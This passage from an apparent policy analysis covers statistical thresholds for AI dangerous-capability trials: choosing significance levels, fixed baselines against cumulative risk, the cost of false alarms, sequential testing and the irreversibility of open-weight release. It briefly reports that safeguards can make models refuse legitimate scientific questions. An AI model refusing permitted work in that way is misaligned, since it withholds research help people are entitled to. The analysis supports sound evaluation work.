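Without a stated error rate, a developer may simply compare its estimate with the threshold. Gupta and colleagues do this for one of their additional criteria, comparing average expert ratings of a plan's chance of success with the historical success rate of real plots. This method flags a system exactly at the threshold about half the time. That rate may be sensible, but someone should choose it deliberately.

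The baseline matters as much as the significance level. Reflection, a company whose models anyone can download, rates its Beam model Limited for biological, chemical, cyber and loss-of-control risks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), this means the model causes no material shift in the balance between attackers and defenders, and no material expansion of threats compared with similar open models. On a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous pathogens, a score of 31% beats the median expert. Beam scored 61%, the best of 13 open models, but another open model scored 60.7%, so Beam adds very little by this measure.

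Comparing each model with its predecessors lets risk build up gradually. The same problem occurs in non-inferiority trials, where each treatment in a series can be slightly worse than the one before and still pass. If every release may be up to 20% riskier than the last, five releases can raise the risk to two and a half times the original. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as people with only the internet, avoids this.

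A usable threshold would specify both the size of the effect and the acceptable risk of missing it. For instance, a framework might require that a system which raises novices' success rate from 5% to 15% have at most a 5% chance of being cleared. A developer would then need about 150 people per group to have a 90% chance of clearing a harmless system. The framework should fix these figures before the trial, because the developer usually runs the test and profits from release.

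### The case against lenient levels

If developers held back every system that did at least as well as the internet in testing, they would hold back about half of the harmless ones. People would lose whatever those systems could have done for medicine or research, and that loss belongs in ω. METR points out that safeguards can also stop models from answering legitimate scientific questions. These refusals will do more harm as models become more useful to scientists.

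Frequent false alarms also make people less likely to act on true alarms. Suppose developers test 1,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous, in trials of 75 people per group.

| Level | False alarms | True alarms | Dangerous systems cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 66 | 34 |
| 53% | 478 | 98 | 2 |

At the lenient level, five alarms in six are false. If people act on every alarm, the lenient rule still prevents far more harm than the 5% rule. But if managers or regulators came to ignore more than a third of its alarms, while always acting on the rarer alarms from the 5% rule, the lenient rule would let through more dangerous systems. An analyst who sets ω on the assumption that people will act on every warning can therefore choose too lenient a level.

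One remedy is to follow a failed result on a lenient first test with more testing instead of a ban. The developer could run the trial with 75 people per group at the 53% level and clear the systems that pass. For the rest, it could add about 255 people to each group and test the combined data at 5%. This would hold back at most 5% of harmless systems and clear at most about 2% of dangerous ones. Testing a harmless system would take about 420 participants on average, compared with 660 if every system went straight to the large trial.

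Developers often lack time for the extra testing. METR notes that developers typically have days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while a thorough trial can take many weeks to run. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year to check the results of quicker tests, and having safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

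That schedule means releasing some models before the evidence is in. METR considers this tolerable only when the developer can tighten safeguards later and the stakes in the meantime are not too high. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten its safeguards, so the loss from wrongly clearing the model may last only until the next trial. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Because ω is lower for a release that can't be undone, the same trial result can justify offering a model through the company's own service but not publishing its files.
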